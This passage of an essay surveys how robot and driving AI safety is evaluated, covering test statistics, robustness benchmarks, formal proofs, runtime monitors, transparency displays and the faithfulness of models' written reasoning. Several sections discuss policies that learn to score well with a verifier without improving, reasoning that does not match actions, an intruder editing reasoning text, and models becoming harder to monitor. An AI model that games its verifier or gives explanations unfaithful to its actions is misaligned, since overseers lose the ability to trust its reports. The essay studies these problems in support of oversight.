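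A new version of the software raises a similar problem. Waymo combines the miles of all its software versions, because separating them would leave too few crashes for a comparison. It uses a separate review before each release to decide whether the new version is ready. If a new version were judged only on its own record, it would need about 14 million miles without a serious crash to show with 95% confidence that its rate was no higher than the human rate of about 0.21 per million miles. Waymo's fleet could drive that far in about three and a half weeks. Showing the same for deaths would take well over a year, and the company might change the software again before then.

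An old version's test record is surely some evidence about a new version, since the two usually share most of their code and training. How strong that evidence is depends on what the engineers changed and whether the change could affect, for example, how the car recognises traffic cones. Someone has to judge that by inspecting the internals, or else run the tests again.

Predicting how safe Waymo's cars will be in a new city requires comparing it with the cities where they already drive. The reduction in injury crashes ranges from 65% in Los Angeles to 90% in San Francisco, so Waymo can reasonably expect a large reduction in another city with similar streets and weather. None of the cities in the comparison gets much snow, and a million more miles in Phoenix would not help predict how the cars handle it.

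### Moving the camera

Robot arms can also score well on a test and then do worse when conditions change, and researchers can study this much faster in simulation. Many use LIBERO, a set of simulated tasks such as putting a bowl on a plate or a bottle in a basket. By 2025, many VLAs succeeded in more than 90% of attempts at these tasks. But LIBERO tests a policy on the same tasks it trained on, with objects in almost the same positions.

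In *LIBERO-PRO*, Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025) changed the objects, their positions, the instructions and the surroundings. In some of these conditions, policies that had scored above 90% never succeeded. OpenVLA and π0, two widely used VLAs, failed every time once an object was more than 0.2 of the simulator's distance units from its usual place. A newer model, π0.5, handled about twice that distance, and in one group of tasks it still succeeded in 38% of attempts after the objects were moved.

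How the policies failed is more informative than their scores. When the experimenters told an arm to pick up the salad dressing but replaced the bottle with alphabet soup, it picked up the soup. When they removed the bottle, the arm reached for the empty spot and closed its gripper on air. When they replaced the instruction with "xxx", it fetched the salad dressing as usual. Zhou and colleagues conclude that the policies had memorised movements and layouts instead of understanding the task.

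Fei, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *LIBERO-Plus*, tested ten policies against seven types of change. These are the success rates of four of them, in per cent:

| Policy | Original | Camera moved | Arm starts in a different pose | New background |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA-OFT | 97.1 | 59.7 | 37.2 | 92.4 |
| π0 | 94.2 | 15.8 | 6.6 | 78.5 |
| UniVLA | 95.2 | 4.3 | 50.3 | 80.0 |
| π0-fast | 85.5 | 66.4 | 24.8 | 67.7 |

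Fei and colleagues call these changes modest, which favors their argument. Some tests turned the camera by only a few degrees, but others doubled its distance from the scene or moved it far around to the side. A person operating the arm through that camera might also need a moment to adjust, but their success rate would hardly fall from 95% to 4%.

The researchers also used tests to choose between explanations. Rewording the instructions did surprisingly little harm to OpenVLA-OFT's performance. The policy might have understood language well, picked out a few keywords, or ignored the instructions. So the researchers gave it no instruction at all, and its success on one group of tasks hardly changed. Then they asked for a different object in the same scene, such as tomato sauce instead of alphabet soup. Success fell almost to zero, and the arm tended to go for the original object. This is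 strong evidence that the policy was mostly ignoring its instructions, and the researchers obtained it without inspecting the model's weights.

Testing even led to a partial repair. Fei and colleagues trained a version of OpenVLA-OFT further on more than 20,000 successful attempts in varied scenes. Its success rate rose from 56% to 93% in tests with the camera moved, but only from 22% to 30% in tests with the arm starting in a different pose. These experiments count against the claim that diagnosis and repair always require inspection. They don't show which part of the network stores the memorised movements, and knowing that might explain why more variety helped much more with the camera change than with the change in starting pose.

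The drop in performance has since become smaller. *RoboSeed* (2026) reports a policy that scores 97% on LIBERO and 80% on the 10,030 altered tasks of LIBERO-Plus, without extra training on such changes. *ΔWAM* (2026) reports another that scores 98% and 88%. However, a policy can improve on the changes testers have thought of and remain vulnerable to others. In *LIBERO-MOR*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2026) tested seven policies with 22 disturbances, including motion blur, delayed commands and irrelevant text in the instructions. Over 93,800 attempts, the policies succeeded 79% to 97% of the time in normal conditions and 40% to 63% with a disturbance.

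Averages hid large differences here as well. Two of the seven policies scored exactly 95% in normal conditions, but with disturbances one scored 57% and the other 50%. Irrelevant text in the instructions reduced OpenVLA-OFT to less than 1% of its normal success rate, and motion blur reduced UniVLA's almost as much. Several other policies kept more than 60% of their normal success rate when given the irrelevant text. A buyer who saw only the normal scores would have no reason to expect either failure, and testers find such weaknesses only if they think to try the disturbances that expose them.

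### Cheap verdicts and credible ones

Every success rate also depends on someone or something deciding which attempts succeeded. Wan, Yue and colleagues (2026), in *No Free Checker*, call this judge a verifier and survey about 150 of them. They compare verifiers by availability, meaning how few resources the verdicts take and how early and often they come, and credibility, meaning how much one can learn about the task from a high score. They find that more available verifiers tend to be less credible.

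Human judges can check most directly whether a robot achieved what the task was meant to achieve, but their time is expensive and they sometimes disagree. A rule in a simulator costs almost nothing to apply. LIBERO's rule checks whether the objects have reached the required state, so an arm can satisfy it and still do the job badly, for instance by knocking over a glass on the way. Wan and colleagues report that in the benchmarks that check safety separately, the policies that complete more tasks are not safer.

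Neural networks can also judge videos of robots, so researchers can score far more attempts than people could watch. But the networks make mistakes that a person would easily avoid, such as counting a failed attempt to open a drawer as a success. The easiest judgments to obtain come from signals inside the robot's policy or world model, such as its uncertainty about the next action. Reading these signals is a simple form of inspection, but Wan and colleagues consider them the least direct evidence of success, because a policy can be confident and wrong. Looking inside a robot therefore does not necessarily produce better evidence than watching what it does.

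A verifier's errors matter more when engineers train a policy to get high scores from it. Training then pushes the policy towards any behaviour that the verifier wrongly accepts, so an error that was rare in ordinary tests can become common. Wan and colleagues suggest scoring the trained policy with verifiers not used in its training. If the original verifier's score has risen but the other verifiers' scores haven't, the policy has probably learned to score well without getting better at the task.

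They also ask researchers to report the number of independent attempts behind every success rate, so that readers can work out the confidence interval. One of the evaluations they list used 20 attempts per task on real robots. The bowl arm also had 20 attempts, and the confidence interval for its success rate ran from 68% to 99%.

Formal methods give the strongest guarantees in the survey, and some cover every movement that a model of the robot allows. These guarantees hold only if the model, the estimate of the robot's state and the written rule all match the real task.

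## What does a mathematical proof about a robot guarantee?

A proof can cover every speed, distance and direction at which a robot can meet an obstacle, including those that no tester thought of, while even 3,000 trials sample only some of them. Engineers first have to write the specification and a model of how the robot decides and moves, and list their assumptions, such as how well the brakes work.

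*Formal Verification of Obstacle Avoidance and Navigation of Ground Robots* (Mitsch, Ghorbal and colleagues, 2016) does all of this for wheeled robots that steer around obstacles.

### Room to brake

In the simplest case, nothing moves except the robot. The specification is that the distance between the robot and every obstacle stays greater than zero. The model treats the robot as a point that drives forward along curves. At each decision, the robot may brake as hard as it can, stay put if it has already stopped, or accelerate along a new curve if the nearest obstacle is far enough away. The assumptions are that the brakes slow the robot by at least b, that it never accelerates by more than A, and that it makes a new decision at least every ε seconds.

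To see how far is far enough, imagine the robot driving straight at a wall with speed v. In the worst case, it has just begun to accelerate and can't reconsider for ε seconds. During that time it covers

vε + Aε²/2

and reaches a speed of v + Aε. Braking to a stop from that speed takes a further

(v + Aε)²/(2b)

Adding the two distances and rearranging gives the minimum safe distance:

v²/(2b) + (A/b + 1)(Aε²/2 + εv)

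A robot that drives at 1 m/s, accelerates and brakes at 1 m/s² and reacts within 0.1 seconds needs up to 0.71 metres to stop. It can travel 0.105 metres before it reacts, accelerating to 1.1 m/s, and then needs 0.605 metres to brake.

The proof has to show that the same distance is enough on every curve and after any number of decisions. It relies on an invariant, a statement that is true at the start and stays true after every step. Here the invariant is that the obstacle is more than v²/(2b) away, the distance the robot needs to stop from its current speed. If the robot accelerates, the safety test has already ensured enough room for the invariant to hold at the next decision. If it brakes, its stopping distance shrinks at least as fast as its distance to the obstacle. The invariant therefore holds after any number of decisions. The proof covers the 1,001st bump too, so a program that changed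 its behaviour there could not go undetected.

Mitsch and colleagues used KeYmaera, a program that builds and checks proofs, which completed 85% of the steps automatically, but people had to supply the invariants. The result holds for any values of v, A, b and ε, so one proof covers many different robots. The distance it requires is sometimes larger than necessary, because the researchers simplified the arithmetic by measuring distance along two fixed axes. An obstacle on the diagonal, for example, has to be about 1 metre away instead of 0.71.

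### When the obstacle moves

A person can walk backwards into a stationary robot. No control rule can prevent this, so moving obstacles require a different specification as well as a larger distance. Under passive safety, a collision can happen only after the robot has stopped.

The new assumption is that obstacles never move faster than some speed V. The robot may need ε + (v + Aε)/b seconds to stop, and an obstacle can come closer by up to V times that stopping time. The robot in the example needs 1.2 seconds, so an obstacle that can approach at up to 1 m/s adds 1.2 metres to the safe distance, which rises from 0.71 to 1.91 metres.

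Under passive safety, a robot could still stop directly in front of a fast obstacle that has no time to avoid it, which Mitsch and colleagues call going "kamikaze". They therefore also prove a stricter property, passive friendly safety, which requires the robot to leave the obstacle enough room to react and brake. If the obstacle takes half a second to react and then brakes at 1 m/s², the required distance increases by a metre, to 2.91 metres.

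These definitions partly determine who is responsible for an accident before it happens. Mitsch and colleagues say they want a robot that is never to blame for a collision, and each specification assigns blame differently. Under another of their definitions, the robot is responsible only for obstacles it could see when it chose its path.

Stronger guarantees also make the robot slower. Take a robot with the same brakes and a faster reaction time of 0.05 seconds, in a doorway where the nearest obstacle is 0.25 metres away. It can safely drive at 0.61 m/s if everything else stands still, but only at 0.12 m/s if something might approach at 1 m/s. With some other settings, the safe speed is zero.

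A robot that never moved would satisfy all of these specifications, so Mitsch and colleagues separately proved that their robot can reach a waypoint and cross an intersection. These proofs required further assumptions about the surroundings. For instance, the obstacle crossing the intersection must keep moving at some minimum speed, because one that stopped there would block the robot forever.

### Three hundred switches

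People wrote the braking rule in a form anyone can read, but a proof about a neural network has to work with the network's weights. One early success involved ACAS Xu, a system that warns unmanned aircraft of possible collisions. It uses the positions, headings and speeds of two aircraft to select one of five messages: clear of conflict, or a weak or strong turn to the left or right. Its developers had stored the right message for each situation in a table of more than 2 gigabytes. That was a lot for certified aircraft hardware, so researchers trained 45 small networks to reproduce the table in less than 3 megabytes.

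In *Reluplex*, Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017) wanted to prove that these networks never select certain wrong messages. Earlier certification methods had included 1.5 million simulated encounters, but a network could still go wrong in situations that fell between those tested.

Each network has 300 ReLUs, units that pass on a positive number unchanged and turn a negative one into zero. A ReLU works like a switch, and once every switch has a setting, the whole network reduces to linear equations. For example, a network with two ReLUs can calculate

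max(0, x) + max(0, −x)

Proving that the network's output never exceeds 1 when x lies between −1 and 1 requires checking only two cases. If x is positive, only the first unit is on and the output is x. If x is negative, only the second unit is on and the output is −x. Neither output can exceed 1. But a network with 300 such units has about 10⁹⁰ combinations of on and off settings, too many to check one at a time.

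The Reluplex program avoids most of this work. It searches for an input that violates the specification, using the simplex method, a standard way of solving linear inequalities. At first it allows some ReLUs to have outputs that don't match their inputs, then repairs the mismatches one by one. It splits the problem into an "on" case and an "off" case for a ReLU only when repeated repairs fail. It also keeps narrowing the range of values each ReLU can take, which often rules out one of the two cases. After it had split on about 10% of the ReLUs, the rest were often already settled. If the search ends without finding a violation, the specification is proved to hold.

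Reluplex proved that the message is never "clear of conflict" in specified situations with another aircraft directly ahead. It proved this for all 42 networks to which the property applied. It also proved a limit on one score for 41 of 45 networks, which took about 110 hours and 1.5 million splits, but ran out of time on the other four.

The program also found that 35 networks violated one property, that "clear of conflict" should never get the worst score when the other aircraft is distant and slow. The networks tend to repeat their previous message, and people later judged this acceptable, so in effect they rejected the specification instead of the networks. For another property, the program found an input where a network contradicted the original table. Simulations had already shown signs of this fault, and the developers retrained the network to fix it.

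Katz and colleagues also addressed the problem that testers have too many possible inputs to try. For a few individual inputs, they proved that no change below a certain size would alter the message. They could prove a similar property for all inputs at once only on small networks. Their program also rounded numbers to save time, so they acknowledge that even its successful proofs are not strict guarantees.

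### Every state the robot can enter

Proving that a network selects a sensible message doesn't prove that the aircraft will miss each other. Katz and colleagues left that question for later work. *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe* (2022) analysed the networks together with the aircraft's motion and found that the networks were unsafe. A network can have every property on a list and still steer an aircraft into a collision.

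To prove something about motion, a program has to follow the robot through time. If a model of the robot has a finite number of states, the program can explore all of its possible runs, a method called model checking. The survey *Formal Specification and Verification of Autonomous Robotic Systems* (2018) describes its use on underwater vehicles. But a moving robot has infinitely many possible states, because its position and speed vary continuously.

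Reachability analysis deals with whole regions of states. Suppose a robot starts somewhere between 0 and 0.1 metres along a corridor and drives at between 0.9 and 1.1 m/s. After a tenth of a second it must be between 0.09 and 0.21 metres along, and after a full second between 0.9 and 1.2. If the wall is at 1.5 metres, the robot can't hit it during that second. With a neural network in control, the analysis also has to bound every command the network could give from anywhere in the region, and then every movement that could follow.

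The exact regions the robot could reach are usually too complicated to compute, so the program uses simpler shapes that are certain to contain them. If the enlarged region stays clear of danger, the robot is safe. If it doesn't, the warning may be a false alarm, because the robot might never enter the extra space. The extra space also tends to grow with each step, which makes it difficult to predict far ahead.

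*The FABRIC Strategy for Verifying Neural Feedback Systems* (Akinwande, Katz and colleagues, 2026) illustrates the present limits. It tested three simulated machines with four to six state variables, such as position and speed, controlled by neural networks of up to 1,000 neurons. One was a simple car that starts inside a square 0.05 units wide, on a map 24 units across, and drives for ten seconds. With the largest network, computing forwards from the start took about 49 minutes. FABRIC also computes backwards from the dangerous states and joins the two calculations, which reduced the time to about 7 minutes. For an aircraft turning in space for one second, the forward calculation took about two hours with the largest network. FABRIC was faster at proving that the aircraft avoids danger, but took three hours to prove that it reaches its goal.

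A vision-language-action model has billions of weights and takes in whole camera images, so these methods are nowhere near covering one directly.

### A small controller behind a large planner

Nath, Yin and Chou (2025), in *Formal Safety Verification and Refinement for Generative Motion Planners*, propose a way around the size limit for this kind of verification, which they put at a few hundred neurons. The planners they want to use often have millions of parameters. They generate a path with the planner and treat that path as fixed, without proving anything about the planner itself. A second network, with at most 100 neurons, is meant to keep the robot on that path. At each step, it receives the differences between the robot's current state and the next few points on the path, and outputs a correction.

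Reachability analysis can handle the small controller. It calculates every state the robot could enter while following that path, from any starting point within a small region and with any disturbance up to a fixed strength. If these states are all safe and the last ones lie within the goal, the path is certified and added to a library. When the robot runs, it follows paths from this library that resemble what the planner would have done.

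Nath and colleagues tried this with several kinds of planner, including vision-language models, in simulations of ground robots and quadcopters and on a real wheeled robot. The method lets engineers get a strict guarantee about a robot whose planner nobody can verify. But the guarantee covers only the paths in the library. If the planner chooses a path to the wrong place, the controller can follow it perfectly, and the proof will still hold as long as the specification counted that place as a goal. For the bowl arm, a similar proof could show that the gripper never hits the table, even when it moves to the wrong bowl.

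### Three ways for a proven robot to fail

The specification may leave out something that matters. *Formal Methods in Robot Policy Learning and Verification* (Manganaris, Giammarino and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a robot in an office building that must keep returning to two offices, never enter the conference room when the room is busy, and visit the break room at least once. Temporal logic, a notation with symbols for "always" and "eventually", can express all of this in one line. A robot that knocked over a chair on every trip would still satisfy the specification. Some requirements are also hard to write down precisely. "The bowl is on the plate" is easy to define for a simulator that stores the position of every object, but nobody has an exact definition of a bowl in terms of camera pixels.

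The sensors may also be wrong, and a robot can keep 0.71 metres from a wall only if it knows where the wall is. If the robot's estimate of its own position may be off by up to 10 centimetres, Mitsch and colleagues add 10 centimetres to the safe distance. *Robust Verification of Controllers under State Uncertainty via Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability Analysis* (Lin, Pinto and Bansal, 2025) deals with harder cases, such as a taxiing aircraft that uses a neural network to estimate its distance from the centre line from camera images. The analysis searches for the worst possible errors within given bounds. As Lin and colleagues point out, engineers can always choose bounds wide enough to include every error, but the wider the bounds, the fewer situations the analysis can certify as safe.

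The bounds usually come from the sensor's data sheet or from measurements. If they come from a statistical estimate, as Mitsch and colleagues note, the guarantee becomes a probability, with all the limits of performance testing. A bound on position error also doesn't help if a laser scanner's beam passes through a glass door and the scanner reports no obstacle.

Finally, the physical robot may not behave like the model. Suppose the floor is wet and the brakes are half as strong as the proof assumes. In the worst case, the robot that kept 0.71 metres from the wall has 0.605 metres left when it starts to brake from 1.1 m/s, but it needs 1.21 metres to stop. It hits the wall at about 0.78 m/s. The proof is still correct, because it doesn't cover brakes this weak. The software can also differ from the model. Mitsch and colleagues verified an algorithm, and they mention a separate project in which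 other researchers proved that a C program implements the algorithm correctly.

### Checking the assumptions as the robot drives

Defenders of proof have a good reply to some of this, which is that the robot can check the assumptions while it runs. Mitsch and colleagues describe ModelPlex, a method that turns a verified model into a monitor. The monitor checks whether the model could have produced the change between the previous sensor readings and the latest ones. If not, for instance because an obstacle has moved faster than V, the robot carries out a fail-safe action such as stopping.

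The monitor also checks each decision before the robot acts on it. When the controller outputs a command to accelerate, the monitor applies the safe-distance formula, and the robot brakes instead if there isn't enough room. The controller can then be anything, including a huge unverified neural network. This may be the most practical use of proof for modern robots, because the size of the network no longer matters. Waymo's cars also have an onboard layer that validates the output of their driving software.

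However, a monitor can react to a false assumption only after the assumption has had some effect. On the wet floor, a tenth of a second of full braking should reduce the robot's speed from 1.1 to 1.0 m/s, but reduces it only to 1.05. The monitor would detect this, but the only fail-safe action is to brake, and the robot is already braking as hard as it can. Detecting weak braking during an ordinary stop earlier in the day would have helped much more, because the engineers could then have halved b in the formula, and the robot would have kept 1.32 metres from the wall. The glass door is harder to detect, because the sensor readings look just like those from an empty corridor. A monitor also can't enforce a requirement that nobody wrote down.

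### The cost of a proof

One of the main objections to formal proof is the amount of work it takes. Verifying seL4, the core of an operating system, took 20 person-years. Better algorithms can reduce the work, as FABRIC did for the simulated car, and AI might be able to find the invariants that Mitsch and colleagues had to supply by hand.

A robot contains plenty of ordinary software, and proofs that were easier to produce would help its makers rule out faults such as memory errors. Such faults can be ruled out by proof because a memory error has an exact definition and a program's behaviour follows from its code. Making proofs easier to produce would not establish how slippery a floor is or what counts as a bowl, and it would not remove the combinations of switches in a large network.

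### Is proof an alternative to inspection?

A proof needs some access to the robot. Reluplex uses every weight in the network, and Mitsch and colleagues need to know the braking rule and the strength of the brakes. But with a monitor, the controller can remain a black box, because the proof concerns only the check on its decisions. Nobody has to understand the network in either case. Katz and colleagues made Reluplex automatic because they thought humans could not understand large networks.

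A proof can allow better predictions of a robot's behavior than an inspector is likely to achieve. If the proof's assumptions hold, somebody standing in the robot's way can know that it will stop in time. They still won't know whether it will turn left or right first, because a proof of safety only rules out certain movements.

Proof also gives limited help with diagnosis. If a robot hits a wall despite a valid proof that it wouldn't, at least one of the proof's assumptions must have been false, so an investigator can start by checking the brakes, the reaction time, the position estimate, and whether the software matches the model. When a proof attempt fails, the verification program may produce an exact input that causes the fault, but this doesn't show what in the network produced the wrong output. The proof doesn't help diagnose failures outside the specification, such as a dropped bowl.

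Some proofs explain behaviour. Anyone who follows the invariant understands that the robot avoids walls because it always leaves itself room to brake. The proof can explain this because people designed the braking rule around that idea, and the invariant states it. The proof with 1.5 million splits establishes its conclusion just as firmly, apart from the rounding, but nobody could learn from it how the network works.

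Even the readable proof covers only part of what the robot does. The algorithm that Mitsch and colleagues studied finds all the safe curves, then picks the one that makes the most progress towards the goal. They left the second step out of the model because the robot is safe whichever of these curves it picks. That makes the proof more general, but anyone who wants to know why the robot turned left has to examine the second step.

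## Is a robot easier to understand when it reports on itself?

If a robot could report why it turned left, nobody would need to examine its program to find out. Engineers have tried connecting a screen or a loudspeaker to the control program, so that people can follow which part of it is running. They have also tried training a neural network to write reasons in ordinary language. Written reasons are easier to read and can cover situations that no programmer foresaw, but they may have had little effect on what the robot did.

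### Six drives on a screen

Wortham, Theodorou and Bryson (2017), in *Improving Robot Transparency*, tested whether people understand a robot better when they can see its program at work. Their robot, R5, is a small tracked machine that searches a space for people, as a rescue robot might after a building collapses. It follows a reactive plan, a set of goals called drives. Each drive has a priority and a condition that starts it. R5 has six, from highest priority to lowest:

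- Sleep shuts the robot down for a while to save its battery. Its priority starts very low and rises until the robot has slept. It can start only near an obstacle, so that nobody trips over a sleeping robot in the middle of the floor.
- Protect Motors stops the robot and signals for help if the motors draw too much current.
- Moving So Look makes the head scan for obstacles whenever the robot is moving.
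- Detect Human starts when a heat sensor picks up something that could be a person. The robot then moves and flashes coloured lights to get the person to walk around in front of it, which confirms the reading.
- Emergency Avoid backs the robot away from a close obstacle and turns it.
- Roam drives the robot around and steers it past obstacles further ahead.

Each drive in the robot's plan sets off a series of smaller steps, which a more urgent drive can interrupt. The robot sends a message over wifi whenever an element of the plan starts, succeeds or fails. A program called ABOD3 draws the plan as a tree and lights up each element as it runs. For the experiments, the researchers hid the lower branches and showed mainly the drives.

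In the first experiment, 45 people watched a five-minute video of R5 in a pen with a researcher and various objects. For 23 of them, the video included the ABOD3 display. The second took place over three days at a science centre in Bristol, where 55 adults watched the real robot for at least three minutes. A large monitor beside the pen showed the display to 27 of them and was switched off for the other 28.

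Everyone then answered the same kinds of question. They gave their impressions of the robot, such as whether it was thinking, how intelligent it was and whether they would want one at home. They also described in their own words the robot's task, why it stopped, why its lights flashed and what the researcher was doing. One researcher, who did not know which group each person was in, scored each description 0, 1 or 2 for accuracy.

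| | Video | Video with display | Live | Live with display |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy of descriptions (0–6) | 1.86 | 3.39 | 1.89 | 3.52 |
| Said they understood the robot's objective | 68% | 74% | 50% | 89% |
| Said the robot was thinking | 36% | 65% | 46% | 56% |
| Rating of its intelligence (1–5) | 2.64 | 2.74 | 2.96 | 3.15 |

The display nearly doubled the accuracy scores in both experiments, and neither gain is likely to be due to chance (p = 0.0065 for the video and p = 0.0013 for the live robot). In the live experiment, people who saw the display were eight years younger on average than those who didn't, and more of them had a degree in science or engineering. But the video groups, which the researchers had matched in advance, showed almost the same improvement.

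The display did not significantly change how intelligent people thought the robot was. It made more people believe the robot was thinking, but only in the video, and that result was borderline (p = 0.050). Wortham and colleagues had expected that seeing the mechanism would instead make people less inclined to describe the robot in human terms.

Even with the display, people earned less than 60% of the points on average. One person with a science or engineering degree wondered whether the robot was mapping the area so that it could throw something into a bucket. Sleep lit up on the display every time the robot rested, but only one person who saw the video with the display gave sleep as the reason it stopped. The researchers decided their question was ambiguous, left it out of the video scores, and reworded it for the live experiment, where six people answered correctly.

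Some of the improvement must have come from reading the labels, since a screen showing "Detect Human" largely answers a question about the robot's task. The labels are useful to a passer-by, and the display reliably shows which drive is running because its signals come from the program that runs the drives. But the names are only the programmers' descriptions, so the screen would still show "Detect Human" if a large dog set off the heat sensor.

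People's own sense of understanding is a poor substitute for these accuracy scores. In the video experiment, two thirds of the people without the display said they understood what the robot was trying to do, but the group averaged less than 2 points out of 6. This is a problem for questionnaires such as the Transparency of Robots Scale (TOROS), which measures how transparent a robot seems to the people rating it, because a robot that gave fluent but false explanations could score well.

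In *The Muttering Robot*, Wortham and Rogers (2017) had a robot report its behaviours aloud as it selected them, for situations where a screen would be impractical. Understanding improved about as much as with the display, and people did not feel significantly different about the robot. However, Theodorou and colleagues point out that audio alone is too slow to keep up with a plan of this kind, so a speaking robot has to leave out most of the steps.

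Some robots report on themselves only when they detect that they are behaving abnormally. Theodorou and colleagues compare this to fixing one black box with another, since a robot is not guaranteed to detect its own misbehaviour. They also concede that noticing a fault is often easier than diagnosing it, so such an alarm can still be useful.

### Reasons in ordinary language

R5 can report its drives only because people wrote them. A vision-language-action model has no list of drives to report, but engineers can train it to generate text.

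A robot's explanation of a decision may be written after the decision has been made. In *An LLM-Explainable DRL Framework for Passenger-Directed Autonomous Driving* (2026), one program chooses a driverless taxi's manoeuvre. A language model then receives a description of that manoeuvre, the passenger's latest request and a summary of the surroundings, and decides whether the passenger needs an explanation. It is meant to offer one when, for example, the taxi slows down for safety after the passenger has asked it to go faster. The language model can't have caused the manoeuvre. If the summary mentions a red light, an explanation that gives the light as the reason will sound right even if the taxi braked for some other reason.

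Other models write their reasons before they act. In this approach, called embodied chain-of-thought, the policy generates a few sentences about the scene and the next step, then uses them as part of the input for computing the movement. Nvidia's Alpamayo-R1 (2025) does this for driving. Its successor, Alpamayo 1.5, takes in video, navigation instructions and the car's recent motion, and produces written reasoning as well as a path. Nvidia's *Which self-driving car AI models can generate a written explanation* (2026) promotes these explanations as a way to audit safety. But *NaviDriveVLM* (2026) describes the reasoning in most earlier work on driving models as mainly an auxiliary signal for explanation, not a separate step that controls the car.

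Text that comes first could be the cause of the movement, but it need not be. Foutter, Cercola and colleagues (2026), in *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Mean What They Say?*, write the probability that such a policy produces reasoning z and action a from an observation o as

π(a, z | o) = π(z | o) × π(a | z, o)

The observation o appears in the last term, so the network can compute the action from the camera images and its own text, or from the images alone. Foutter and colleagues therefore distinguish functional reasoning, which improves the robot's performance, from faithful reasoning, which reflects how the policy arrives at its action. A model might drive better because it writes something first, even if the reasons it writes don't determine its path.

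Under their strictest definition of faithfulness, an intervention that changes the written decision from "keep lane" to "turn right" must make the car turn right, and no other route through the network may restore the original plan. An engineer can run the same test on the bowl arm. If its text is "the gripper is around the bowl, so close it", the engineer can change this to "the gripper is still above the bowl, so keep lowering it". If the arm still closes its gripper at the same moment, the text does not explain why the bowl fell.

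### Swapping the stove for the cream cheese

Trinh, Azam and colleagues (2026), in *Altered Thoughts, Altered Actions*, carried out such interventions on DeepThinkVLA, a policy that writes a short piece of reasoning before each group of ten actions. They used ten simulated tasks from LIBERO set in the same scene, so the camera images don't show which task the robot should do. They changed the names of objects in the instruction, the reasoning or both. For example, they changed "turn on the stove" to "turn on the cream cheese box".

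In one condition, the researchers gave the policy a wrong instruction but correct reasoning. To get that reasoning, they ran the policy separately with the current image and the correct instruction, and copied the text it wrote. Each condition had 600 attempts.

| Instruction | Reasoning | Success compared with normal runs |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | Altered to name the wrong objects | 20.8 points lower |
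| Wrong | Written by the policy from the wrong instruction | 85.8 points lower |
| Wrong | Correct | 38.0 points lower |

The written reasoning clearly affects what this robot does. Correct reasoning recovered 47.8 of the 85.8 points lost because of the wrong instruction. Success rose in all ten tasks, which would happen by chance about once in a thousand experiments.

The reasoning is not the only influence on the movements, though. If the instruction had affected them only through the reasoning, correct reasoning would have restored normal performance, and wrong reasoning would have done as much damage as a wrong instruction. Trinh and colleagues had predicted that a gap of 5 to 15 points would remain, but the gap was 38 points. Inserting text from outside might itself have lowered the success rate, but they did not measure this effect. Unless it explains the gap, the wrong instruction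 must still have influenced the movements directly.

An operator can use this influence to correct a robot. Trinh and colleagues cite an earlier experiment on embodied chain-of-thought in which success on the hardest tasks rose from 32% to 80% when the robot's reasoning was rewritten to include people's feedback. An intruder who could edit the reasoning text could also misdirect the robot.

*When Reasoning Helps Action* (2026) describes a second set of experiments on DeepThinkVLA, which makes the reasoning look much less useful. Researchers deleted the reasoning text, replaced it with gibberish or altered particular claims in it, such as whether the robot was holding something or which object it was dealing with. None of this significantly changed how often the robot succeeded. The text did affect the robot's movements, though, since deleting it changed the gripper command in 18.6% of the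 groups of actions and replacing it with gibberish changed the command in 22.2%.

The meaning of the text seemed to have very little effect on what the robot did. When the researchers reversed the statement about whether the gripper should close on the target, the gripper command changed in 18.8% of cases, about as often as when they deleted all the text. The arm's approach to the object shifted by an average of 0.1 millimetres. The policy's developers had trained it further to make its actions depend more on its reasoning, but a person who corrected the text could not rely on the movement changing to match.

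These results may be compatible. Trinh and colleagues chose ten tasks in which only language specifies the goal. They found that altering the reasoning did less damage on LIBERO's other tasks, where the scene often makes the goal clear. The policy may use its text mainly for what the images leave open, such as which object to reach for, and rely on the images for the details of the movement. If so, the reasoning would help an observer predict which object the arm will reach for, but would be poor evidence about why the gripper closed too early.

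In some other models, changing the reasoning does change the action. Trinh and colleagues cite a study of the policy GraspVLA in which researchers paired instructions with reasoning from different tasks. GraspVLA carried out the task in the reasoning 94% of the time and never the one in the instruction. *The belief-action gap in language model agents* (2026) reports that when researchers inserted most of the reasoning from one decision into another, the agent's preferred action matched the inserted reasoning in 69% of cases. *GridDriver* (2026), a paper on a driving model, also found that changing the language influences the planned path, but that the model's reasoning is still not reliably consistent or tied to what the cameras show.

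### Planning to yield without slowing down

Checking whether a car's stated reasoning matches its path is easier than intervening, and it can expose reasoning that can't be faithful. Foutter and colleagues used an image generator to add hazards, such as fires and falling cyclists, to 66 real driving scenes. A car that understood the hazard should have changed both its reasoning and its path. The driving model Alpamayo 1.5 changed its reasoning appropriately in 16.9% of the scenes and its path in 15.4%, but it changed both, with the path following from the reasoning, in only 4.6%. In one scene, it wrote a plan to yield to a cyclist but steered to the side without slowing down.

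These percentages show that a sensible sentence about a cyclist is weak evidence that the car will brake. They don't measure how safely the model drives. None of the models had trained on generated images, and another AI model, Gemini, judged the responses.

Better driving doesn't guarantee better explanations. Foutter and colleagues compared two versions of the driving model Alpamayo on 200 samples, one from before and one from after reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good results. The later version often planned more accurate paths even when its written reasons had stayed the same or got worse.

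The researchers then tried to train for agreement. They built a critic, Pinocchio, that checks five links, including whether the description fits the scene, whether the justification follows from the description, and whether the path carries out the decision. When they trained a planner only to produce accurate paths, 43% of its outputs on about 20,000 new driving scenes passed all five checks. Adding Pinocchio's scores as a reward raised this to 61% and increased the average path error by about 4%. On the scenes with added hazards, this planner got both reasoning and path right 7.6% of the time, which Foutter and colleagues present as 1.6 times Alpamayo's result. However, the comparison appears to be five scenes against three, far too few to establish an improvement.

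Agreement is also weaker than faithfulness, as Foutter and colleagues acknowledge. A network could compute a path in some other way and write reasons that fit it. Rewarding agreement might even encourage this, because the critic evaluates only the result.

Models may also need their written reasoning less over time. In *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), the UK AI Security Institute reported that the most advanced models increasingly solve hard problems without visible reasoning. Wang and colleagues at OpenAI found in *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) that this ability closely tracks improvements in pretraining, the first stage of training, in which a model learns from large amounts of general data.

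### A car that has to use its concepts

Engineers can remove the route that lets a network bypass its explanation. Kenny, Dharmavaram and colleagues (2026) did this with CW-Net in *Explainable deep learning improves human mental models of self-driving cars*. Researchers at MIT and the driverless-car company Motional developed the system and tested it in a real car.

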